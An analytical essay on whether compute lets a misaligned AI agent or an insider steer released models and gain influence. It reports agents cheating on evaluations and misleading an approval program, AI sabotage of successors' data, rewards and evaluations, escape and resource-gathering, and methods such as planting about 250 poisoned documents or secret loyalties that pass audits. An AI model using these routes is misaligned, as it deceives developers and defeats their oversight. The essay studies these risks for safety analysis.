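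An online essay, *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI*, identifies another disadvantage of escaping: an escaped AI would have to hide, improve itself and gather resources, and these tasks interfere with one another. Large training runs could give it away, for example, but without them it would fall behind competing AI projects. A reader objected that large training runs are easy to keep secret, since outsiders know almost nothing about those at several small AI companies. The author agreed but replied that the data centres presumably know who their customers are. The objection is reasonable for the public, who can't see inside a data centre, but weaker for the supplier, who has to deliver the chips and collect the money. An escaped AI might still get past a supplier by using a front company or a human partner.

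Shlegeris accepts the sceptic's premise that the agent can't take the compute with it and could sell it only at a large loss. The sceptic concludes that the compute gives no power outside the company. Shlegeris concludes that the agent has a reason to stay near the chips and use them to change things that will leave the company. He mentioned later models, and also military technology that the company's AI might help to build.

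Staying also has risks for the agent, because people could still watch it, cut its budget or shut it down. OpenAI took only a week to move away from Astra. The agent could keep using the chips only as long as its work looked useful and harmless. The argument also depends on AI doing far more of the research than it does now, since people still approve the results and set the priorities. It is about what would benefit a misaligned agent, and is not evidence that any agent has reasoned this way. In the ROME and Hugging Face cases, investigators found agents crossing boundaries during training or testing, but no sign of a plan to build up power over time.

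The resale price of chip-hours is a poor measure of what they could be worth to an agent. A week on 1,000 H100s might earn $12,000 from mining. An agent could instead use that week to run experiments that change how the company trains its next model, which the company would then distribute itself.

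## Can whoever directs the experiments shape the models that are released?

An experiment has no effect outside the company until its result changes a model that customers use. Several people have to act before that happens, and any of them can stop it. Whoever directs the experiments must either persuade these people or get a change past them without their noticing.

### From an experiment to a release

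Suppose a developer asks an AI agent to make its next model less likely to flatter users. The agent chooses which training methods to try, so it can leave out one that would have worked. It also runs the experiments and summarizes the results. If it tries 200 variations and reports only the best five, the researcher who reads the summary may not notice what is missing.

The research team decides what to adopt from the agent, which might be a dataset, a reward or a change to the model's design. A dataset gives the model examples to imitate. A reward is the score that reinforcement learning trains the model to raise, and it can strengthen behaviour nobody intended. A new design might make the model's reasoning harder for people to follow, so they miss later problems.

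Staff then check the change on larger models and decide whether to include it in the final training run. That run begins with pretraining, in which the model learns from a huge amount of text, and continues with post-training, which turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. The developer tests the model, and the leadership decides whether to release it.

People still approve the costly runs and the releases, but they rely heavily on agents to do so. According to Pistillo and colleagues, agents now generate and filter pretraining data, supply rewards in post-training, build the tests and summarise the findings, while people review less than 0.01% of what the agents do. A chief scientist would presumably reject a model she knew was misaligned, but her knowledge of the model might come from tests that agents wrote and summarised.

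### Agents with permission to change a model

The best evidence that agents' experiments can change a model's behaviour comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten faults in small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The faults included deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong).

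Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip and sent it to a separate evaluator. The agents saw the scores but not the test questions, and shared their results on a forum. They repeated this process for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped improving.

For all ten faults, the best method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. For seven of the faults, the team collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers, and the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. That comparison favours the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a result and the agents' figure is the highest of roughly 150 noisy scores.

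In a smaller test that came closer to a commercial release, a weaker model changed the behaviour of a stronger one with a small dataset. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) of Claude Opus 4.8, trying more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and brought the checkpoint to an alignment score of 65%, against 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The 65% may overstate what Sonnet 5's data achieved, because the checkpoint had already received some alignment training and Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same audit that produced the score.

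Chen and colleagues also found cheating by agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the program that approved proposals, for example by planning to present forbidden training data as something generic. None of the methods the team reported came from cheating. But the program that approved proposals also ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and may have had the same blind spots as the agents.

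### How much data a hidden change needs

Sonnet 5 added its 2,400 examples with everyone's knowledge. An agent or an employee acting in secret would want to add as few as possible.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how few planted documents are needed to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted documents in the training data that taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

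Those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The pattern was similar in fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset), where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 did little to change how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

An agent that prepares training data could add 250 documents without using noticeable compute. However, producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour anyone could plant. Teaching a model to pursue a goal across many situations would probably take more data, and Souly and colleagues did not determine how much.

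### Preferences that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pass on a preference to another model through data that doesn't mention it. Cloud and colleagues named this "subliminal learning" in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the procedure. They told a "teacher" model that it loved cats and asked it to continue lists of random numbers. After filtering out everything except the numbers, they trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of these lists and asked it to name its favourite animal. The student named cats more often than it had before the training.

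Cloud and colleagues explained this by the starting point that teacher and student share. If training gives the teacher a preference, it shifts the teacher's parameters slightly, and the shift also affects which numbers the teacher writes. Training an identical model to reproduce those numbers tends to move its parameters in the same direction. A model with different parameters has no reason to move the same way, and Cloud and colleagues largely failed to pass preferences between different base models. (A base model is what a developer has after pretraining.)

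Three follow-ups compared students that shared the teacher's base model with students that did not. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small Pythia and OLMo models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) used a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead of a preference. It trained the student on answers that a teacher good at counting letters gave to unrelated questions.

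| Follow-up | Same base model as the teacher | Different base model |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | In 97% of runs with Pythia, the student favoured the animal more than every control did | 14% of runs between Pythia and OLMo |
| *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* | The student named cats in 57–80% of answers | A few percent, up from none |
| *Beyond Owls* | Accuracy at counting letters rose by 16.8 points | 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control |

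A shared base model does not seem strictly necessary, but transfer is usually weak or absent without one. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction.

The effect is also fragile. In one of the tests by Nief and colleagues, a Qwen model's preference for wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the opening instruction matched the one used in training, but only to 12.9% without that instruction. The effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's parameters instead of using LoRA, a common shortcut that trains only a small add-on. But Tang and colleagues found transfer when training all the parameters of a 160-million-parameter model, so the effect can occur without LoRA.

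Ordinary text may carry traits further than numbers do. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that developers who train a new model on an earlier model's answers and reasoning are in effect telling the new model to be the same kind of entity, which would make successive models resemble each other. But imitation doesn't always work. *AgentHabit* (2026) trained Gemma 4 12B on records of Anthropic's Opus carrying out tasks. This barely changed the similarity between the two models' working habits, which went from 0.604 to 0.601 with one training method and to 0.607 with another.

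In subliminal learning, a model trained on data written by another model, the teacher, picks up the teacher's traits even when the data seems unrelated to them. A developer has the most reason to worry about this if it builds several releases on one base model and uses the earlier ones to write training data. Moving to a new base model would remove much of the effect. The transfer doesn't depend on any intent in the teacher, so a trait could pass on without serving anyone's goals.

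### Damage from a badly designed reward

A model "hacks" a reward when it earns a high score without doing the task, for example by editing the tests that are supposed to check its code. In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which reported that reward hacking can lead to broader misalignment. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, suggests how this could happen. A model that repeatedly trains against a flawed test may learn a general habit of pursuing whatever the evaluator can be made to reward, and carry that habit into other tasks.

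An agent that writes training tasks could therefore alter the next model without planting any documents, by leaving a loophole in the tasks, either deliberately or by mistake. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that even agents with no bad intentions could produce safety research that looks convincing but contains errors that neither they nor people notice. The company would then release a misaligned model while believing it had solved the problem.

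Attempts to repair the damage can also hide it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can confine the bad behaviour to particular contexts rather than remove it. A developer that never tests those contexts would conclude that the remedy had worked.

### The misalignment cycle

Agents could also corrupt the next model on purpose, and Pistillo and colleagues fear this could start a "misalignment cycle". A misaligned agent working on the next model might poison that model's training data, distort its rewards or hold back research that would have fixed the misalignment. It might also sabotage the evaluations so that the developer doesn't find out. The developer would then use the new model to develop its successor, and the process would repeat with a more capable agent.

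Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, call the corruption of a later model "successor sabotage". They point out that companies use their most powerful systems internally for months before releasing them. A model that no one outside the company has examined could therefore start work on its successor.

For the cycle to continue, each model must reliably pass its goals to the next. If each handover succeeded 80% of the time, the original goals would survive five handovers about a third of the time. More capable agents might raise that rate, but the developer would also have better tools for finding the problem.

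The agents would also have to prefer successors that share their goals. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) told five open-weight models to imagine that they had built a more capable successor and could decide whom it would follow. The models chose the operator, the party they were working for, in 96% of answers.

Hao and Ho then trained versions of each model on 1,200 short dialogues about what the word "I" refers to when the model uses it. The dialogues expressed no wishes or values. Versions that learned to identify with their model family, their goal or their preferences made the successor a continuation of themselves in 43% to 48% of answers. When another question let them adjust the successor's training data, all the trained versions usually gave extra weight to their own idea of what they were.

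The models were answering multiple-choice questions about an imaginary situation and had no tools to act on their answers. The original 96% is mildly reassuring about models as developers ship them. But the answers changed a great deal after training on data that contained nothing about successors. A developer could cause a similar change by accident when it writes a description of what its model is.

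Models might also pick up the idea from their training text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) concludes that writing about misaligned AI can make models misaligned. One of its test questions comes from a passage in the fictional scenario *AI 2027* where an AI works out how to make its successor loyal to itself.

Agents given a real model to train showed little ambition in AI Village's informal experiment, *AIs finetune their own leader*. Several current models received tools to fine-tune a model that would lead them. They first chose a model too small for the job. The LessWrong version of the write-up reports that they eventually taught a larger one a 22-row style guide that encouraged decisiveness and capital letters. The agents may not have cared who led them because the group had nothing important to decide.

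An agent's preferences could also affect its research without the agent intending it. *Value Leakage* (2026) told models to send money to various recipients through a tool that always returned an error, and counted how often they tried before giving up. All of the models persisted longer for some recipients than for others, generally the ones they said they liked more. An agent might similarly give up sooner on experiments whose likely outcome it disliked, and a researcher reading its report would see only that the idea had failed.

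### Secret loyalties

A human insider could use the same steps to give a model a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or system while appearing to work normally. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that models secretly loyal to the head of an institution could help that person seize power.

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first test models with a limited secret loyalty. They trained Qwen models of three sizes to favour one politician in certain conversations and behave normally otherwise. The models showed the loyalty in about 70% of the conversations meant to trigger it and almost never in others. Auditors who could only question the finished models rarely detected it, though checks of the training data found planted examples.

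An insider has advantages that an agent lacks. She knows what the loyalty is for, and if the company releases the model, she can keep using it as an ordinary customer after losing her job and compute budget. But she has more to fear, because she could go to prison. A senior executive would be better placed than an engineer, because he could order the change himself and decide who could see the data.

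### Does more compute give more influence?

Some of the largest effects described here took very little compute. Adding 250 documents to a dataset takes almost none. Chen and colleagues tested about 150 methods for correcting one fault, at half an hour each, or roughly 75 chip-hours of training. A diverted week on 1,000 chips would be enough to run that search more than 2,000 times. But spending the whole week on experiments that nobody read would not change the released model.

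The ability to make a hidden change to a model seems to depend more on someone's role in developing it than on how much compute they control. The people and agents best placed to make one are those who prepare the data, write the rewards or run the final tests. Timing also matters, because a change made late in post-training is followed by less training that could undo it.

The amount of compute matters more for someone who wants colleagues to adopt an idea openly. Teams trust large tests more than small ones, and whoever controls the chips for large tests can decide which ideas get one. An agent with that authority could give its preferred design a large test and rival designs only small, inconclusive ones, without falsifying anything. More compute also allows more attempts, which makes it easier to find a change that passes the company's tests, whether or not the change is good.

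Information can partly make up for having fewer chips. When Chen and colleagues stopped their agents from reading one another's results, the agents closed about 17% of the gap to a perfect score on sycophancy, instead of about 23%. Each setup was run only once, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### What could stop a change before release

Most experiments, including some successful ones, never affect a released model. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* describes an earlier Anthropic project in which agents found a promising training method. When Anthropic applied it to Claude Sonnet 4 with the company's own training systems, the improvement was 0.5 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic acknowledged that its agents tend to exploit quirks of the models and datasets they work with. A misaligned agent that tested a hidden change on small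 models would face the same difficulty, with fewer chances to try again.

Evaluations may catch a change that does reach the final model, but they are not reliable. Pistillo and colleagues cite a case in which standard alignment tests could not distinguish Anthropic's production models from "Hacker-Opus", a model researchers had trained to be misaligned. Inspecting the training data looks more promising, given what Lamerton and Roger found, but it helps less if the same agents prepare and inspect the data.

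Later training may erase a change, but the evidence conflicts. Souly and colleagues trained a model with a backdoor that made it switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. They did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training. They cite one earlier study in which backdoors planted during pretraining survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. In another study they cite, larger models were more likely to keep backdoors that researchers had added after pretraining. It is also uncertain whether beneficial changes would last, since Chen and colleagues did not test whether their corrections would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

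None of these studies documents a released model that an agent or an insider secretly steered. Souly and colleagues and Lamerton and Roger built their own test models, Hao and Ho asked hypothetical questions, and Chen and colleagues worked openly on an early checkpoint. Agents do already influence released models by writing code and preparing data that people asked for. A developer might not know about a successful hidden change, so the lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened.

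## How much does a released model influence people outside the company?

A change that survives training and testing reaches a very large audience once the company releases the model. OpenAI announced on 29 September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users, up from 900 million in February, according to ПРАЙМ's Russian news report *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026) reports that more than 100 million people were paying for it by December.

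Those numbers measure reach. A model has influence only if some of its users think or act differently because of it, and the weekly user count includes people who only ask ChatGPT to convert cups into grams. In *Expanding access to AI with ChatGPT Ads*, OpenAI tells advertisers that people's decisions "take shape" in ChatGPT, but it has advertising to sell, so experiments on persuasion are better evidence.

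### What one conversation can do

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults each talk with one of 19 models. Each model had instructions to argue for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. They moved 9.4 points further towards the model's position than people who had no such conversation.

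Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. The team estimated that training a model with 100 times as much compute as the largest of the time would add only 3.2 points. So the choices that researchers test in post-training experiments may affect persuasiveness more than the size of the final run. The share of claims that fact-checking rated as accurate was about 12.5 points lower for the more persuasive version. Giving a model information about the participant increased its persuasiveness by less than half a point on average.

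*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders. In four experiments, 6,923 participants chatted by text with a model or a person, without being told which. The human persuaders included debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

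| Persuader | Average shift in points, compared with a chat about something neutral |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they supply. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the team made the models write at human speed and length, the models did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants were hardly more likely to suspect a partner of lying when more of its claims were false.

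In the last of the four experiments, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat. Talking to canvassers whose firm had fundraised for the charity for seven years raised it by 7 pence.

### After the conversation ends

Most of this effect fades. In the 2025 study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Neither still had an effect on donations.

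Ordinary use also differs from the experiments. The participants were paid volunteers who had agreed to a long discussion, and the models were instructed to win it. Both teams doubt that many people would keep up such conversations on their own. People may also be harder to persuade about a choice they already care about. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment before the 2024 US election in which about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

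A model can also persuade without being told to. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which chatbots' summaries of historical events shifted readers' social and political opinions. *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026) reports that this happened even when the question was neutral and the facts were right. This is much closer to how a built-in disposition would influence people, since the user asks for information and the model's leaning affects what it selects and emphasises.

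Few conversations with AI touch on politics. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, found political content in 3.9% of 4.3 million public conversations. Most users in those political conversations wanted information, a draft or help with a document, and few stated an opinion. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* puts politics at about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, about the same share as home furnishing. Only 3% of those political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation, but nearly half ended in an explanation, which can also be politically slanted.

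Neither sample represents chatbot users in general. The conversations in Zu's sample came from people who had agreed to publish them or had shared them online, and a spring 2026 Epoch AI survey found that only about 4% of US adults had used Claude in the past week.

### From 1.2 billion users to people persuaded

Suppose that someone gave ChatGPT a leaning on one policy, such as a tax on meat. A rough estimate of its effect in one week is:

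people persuaded = weekly users × share who discuss politics × share of those who discuss this policy × (shift in points ÷ 100)

The first number is 1.2 billion. The second has a low value of 0.5%, from Free Systems, and a high value of 3.9%, from Zu. Both percentages are shares of conversations rather than users, so they may be too low for people who chat every day. The third is a guess that one political user in ten raises this policy. The shift is the 9.4 points from the 2025 study. Dividing by 100 assumes that opinions are spread evenly along the scale, so that moving everyone by one point takes one person in a hundred across the middle.

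With the high value, 46.8 million people discuss politics, 4.7 million of them discuss the policy, and about 440,000 change sides. Multiplying by 1.9 ÷ 12.9, the fraction of the effect that remained after five to ten months in the 2026 study, allows for fading.

| | 3.9% discuss politics | 0.5% discuss politics |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 440,000 | 56,000 |
| Five to ten months later | 65,000 | 8,300 |

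All four figures assume that the model's replies push a view as strongly as the replies in the experiments did. If a subtle slant had a tenth of that effect, the lowest figure would be 830 people worldwide. The figures also cover only one week. If different people raised the policy every week, a year's total could be up to 52 times as large. If the same people kept returning to it, the total would depend on whether the effects of repeated conversations add up, which nobody has tested at this scale.

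Only the number of users is well measured here, and the other quantities could change the result more than a thousandfold. In a country with 5% of ChatGPT's users, the table's figures would range from about 400 to 22,000 people. That many people could decide a very close referendum but would not change the result of most elections.

The low figures might take little compute to reach, since Chen and colleagues changed a model's behaviour with only a small dataset. Someone acting in secret would worry more about being caught than about compute.

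### The update that flattered users

People outside the companies have noticed several changes to released models. The best-documented one that came from training is OpenAI's 25 April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version praised almost anything users told it, and in one widely shared exchange it congratulated someone who had stopped taking medication.

OpenAI explained afterwards that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward that kept flattery in check. The update did well in automated tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

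Users complained within a couple of days. On 27 April OpenAI edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI then added sycophancy to the tests a model must pass before release. It is unknown how many users acted on the flattery in the meantime.

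A small change in training had therefore got past tests and human reviewers and reached a product with about 500 million weekly users. But nobody had wanted the result, so it gave nobody power. It was also easy to notice, and users would have shared far fewer screenshots of a model that was slightly too favourable to one political party.

### Grok's instructions

Most of the changes to Grok in 2025 involved no training. xAI (now SpaceXAI) runs Grok as a chatbot and as an account that answers posts on the social network X. In February, users got Grok to reveal an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without asking, and the company removed it.

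On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. Users noticed within hours. xAI said that someone had changed the account's instructions without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time that day. The company reversed the change and began publishing Grok's system prompts, which made it easier for outsiders to check later edits.

In July xAI itself loosened Grok's instructions, telling it among other things not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said that the faulty instructions were active for 16 hours and that the underlying model was not at fault. It deleted posts, apologised and changed the instructions again. A week after the incident, the US Department of Defense announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, so the damage to the company's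 standing was limited.

The same month, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on contested subjects. Its published instructions did not call for this. xAI said the model could identify xAI as its developer and searched for the company's view. This behavior is closer to a disposition from training, and xAI tried to correct it with new instructions.

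According to xAI, the person behind the May change altered a public chatbot's behavior with a few sentences. That person needed access to the chatbot's instructions but no research compute. Such an edit works immediately and its author can change it daily, but its effect ends as soon as someone deletes it. A disposition from training is harder to remove because the company has to retrain the model or go back to an older one.

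### The model that users wanted back

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Users reacted the same day. Many preferred the old model's warmth, and some described losing a friend. By the next day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and OpenAI later made GPT-5 warmer.

OpenAI kept GPT-4o available in ChatGPT for about six more months. In January 2026 it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, and it retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February despite renewed protests. If the percentage refers to the roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, about 800,000 people were still choosing GPT-4o.

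Here, training GPT-4o had created a lasting attachment among its users, strong enough to change OpenAI's decision. In Emerson's terms, the users had some power because OpenAI wanted their subscriptions, and they lost most of it as their numbers fell. There is no sign that GPT-4o had been steering them towards this. A misaligned model could benefit from the same kind of loyalty, at least for a while, because the company would lose customers if it shut the model down.

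### Code, purchases and official advice

A model can affect people through the code it writes as well as by persuading them. When *Accelerating the next phase of AI* was published, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had just over 2 million. But code that one programmer accepts from Codex may run on the computers of many people who have never used an AI model.

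Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years earning the trust of the maintainer of xz Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux, and then hid a backdoor in it. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered it in March 2024, before it had reached most systems, while investigating why logins were taking half a second longer than usual. A coding model with a hidden disposition could attempt something similar in many projects at once, and programmers already accept code from coding models. However, code stays on record, so one discovery could lead investigators to the rest. Outsiders would have much less to inspect if a model influenced people through private conversations.

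Agents that act for their users may also influence them without persuading them. Mediasat reports that OpenAI's "dots", personal agents that run continuously, watch a user's email and calendar, browse websites and can pay for purchases. The user has to confirm each payment. But if a dot compared twenty products and presented three, a bias towards one seller could affect which three the user saw.

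Advice to officials could matter even more. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper in 2025 that he quite often asked ChatGPT and a French chatbot for a second opinion. Changing a $900 billion defence budget by 0.1% would move $900 million, more than any plausible effect of the meat-tax leaning. Wise, Zhou and colleagues ran the nearest experiment, *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025). They asked 336 people to decide whether to change US defence spending. Those who consulted a chatbot that framed the issue around particular values made significantly different choices from those who consulted a neutral one.

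These were members of the public with no real budget. An official has to argue with colleagues, lobbyists and a finance ministry, which should weaken the effect of a chatbot's framing. Specialists also disagree about whom it would be most dangerous to persuade. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) surveyed eight experts for *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, and the experts gave conflicting rankings of five scenarios, each about one decision-maker inside an AI company.

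### Can anyone direct the influence?

A sceptic can accept this evidence and still doubt that it amounts to power. Influence is hard to aim at one goal when it is spread thinly over a billion people who ask about different things and hear from other sources. A trained disposition also stays the same when circumstances change. A model that favours a bill may go on favouring the wrong version after parliament amends it, whereas a political campaign can change its message overnight.

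Competition strengthens the objection. Google reports a billion monthly users for Gemini, and Meta reported more than a billion for its assistant in 2025, according to TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia*, a Polish news report. Those figures are not comparable with ChatGPT's weekly count, but they are large enough for a rival's answers to offset a leaning in ChatGPT. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes how Anthropic measures political bias in Claude and tries to prevent it. Persuasive models also aren't hard to build. In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had a second model choose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies from a small open-weight model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with one version of GPT-4o.

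Chatbots may also be limited in the kind of influence they can have. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* tested whether GPT-4 could make 1,968 people more or less sure of their views. If the result in its title holds generally, chatbots would be better at creating doubt than at building the committed support that most political movements need.

Competing models offset each other's influence only if they lean in different directions and people consult more than one. Developers train on much of the same text, so their models may share some leanings. Many people probably use a single chatbot, and OpenAI claimed in early 2026 that users spent four times as long in ChatGPT as in the next largest AI app. When a model leaves something out and the user doesn't know to ask about it, the user gets no competing view from another model.

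Hackenburg and colleagues point to a kind of influence that is easier to direct. If every campaign relies on the same few models, the suppliers gain leverage by deciding which positions those models will argue for. A company can announce as policy that its model will refuse to argue for a position, apply the refusal to everyone who asks, and revise it at any time. An insider or an AI agent working in secret, by contrast, would have to choose a leaning months before release, keep it too faint for users to notice, and hope that the subject still mattered when people began to ask about it.

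## Does research compute strengthen the company in markets and politics?

A developer can also gain power by selling its models, without changing anyone's opinions. Experiments improve the next model, a better model brings in customers and investors, and the company spends much of their money on more compute. Governments may then listen to the company because it is rich, or because they need or fear what its models can do. Research compute strengthens the company only if these steps happen, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

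### Ten billion dollars per gigawatt

In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, compared the company's computing capacity with its annualised revenue (recent revenue projected over a full year).

| End of year | Capacity, gigawatts | Annualised revenue | Revenue per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | $2 billion | $10 billion |
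| 2024 | 0.6 | $6 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | 1.9 | Over $20 billion | About $10.5 billion |

Friar argued that more compute would have brought OpenAI customers and revenue sooner. She may be right, but the steady ratio of revenue to compute is weak evidence for her claim. Both grew about tenfold in two years, so their ratio would have stayed roughly the same whether or not one caused the other. Revenue could also be driving compute, since a company that expects more customers rents more chips.

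The capacity figures also combine research with inference. If R&D took about three quarters of capacity in 2024 and half in 2025, as Epoch AI's estimates suggest, R&D capacity was about 0.44 gigawatts at the end of 2024 and 0.95 a year later. Revenue per gigawatt of R&D capacity would then have risen from about $14 billion to $21 billion, so the ratio would not be constant for research alone. Research also affects revenue after a delay, because a model on sale in 2025 came partly from research done in 2024. Three yearly figures are too few to estimate that delay.

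### More revenue from a smaller fleet

At the end of 2025, Anthropic was earning about $6,900 a year per H100-equivalent chip, compared with about $11,500 for OpenAI. Anthropic had about 68% as many H100-equivalents as OpenAI. Its revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*, and $2.55 billion in the first nine months, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026). The difference gives revenue of about $2.05 billion for the last quarter, or $8.2 billion annualised, which is the basis for the per-chip figure.

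Anthropic's revenue then grew much faster than it would have at a fixed ratio to compute. It was about $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, $11.6 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third, or $68 billion annualised. Press reports put OpenAI's annualised revenue at over $40 billion in August and near $70 billion in late September, though the higher figure came from unnamed sources. Anthropic had the smaller fleet at the start of the year, but its revenue had roughly caught up with OpenAI's or passed it by the third quarter.

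Anthropic did buy more compute in that time. Mint reports that its compute and infrastructure expenses for the first nine months rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, from a year earlier. Revenue rose by 1,206%. Revenue per dollar of these expenses therefore rose from about $0.58 to $1.77, so the quantity of compute explains only part of the growth. Better models plausibly explain much of the rest, because customers pay more for a model that can finish a programming task. But demand for coding agents also grew across the industry, and the accounts don't separate the two effects.

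The next link, from revenue to more compute, depends heavily on investors. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, describes a flywheel in which revenue pays for compute. But Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure, equal to 13 years of its revenue at the third quarter's rate. About half of the spending falls due by the end of 2030, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that the company had raised $141 billion and still held $131 billion of it.

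Investors are betting that later models will earn much more. If they stopped believing this, Anthropic would have trouble paying for new chips even if its experiments kept working. Growth has already slowed from 144% between the first and second quarters to 47% between the second and third, although Mowshowitz expected it to pick up again.

### What an extra chip adds to research

The first link in the chain runs from experiments to better models, and its strength depends on whether a developer can replace compute with researchers or AI agents. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe research with a production function, a formula that gives output from the quantities of inputs:

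F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is research compute and L is research labour, whether human or AI. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much compute counts relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute, a firm that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per unit of labour. The two inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

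The table gives research effort for an equal weighting (γ = 0.5), starting from one unit of each input.

| Labour | Compute | Effort if σ = 2 | Effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1 | 4.33 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 1 | 30.25 | 1.98 |
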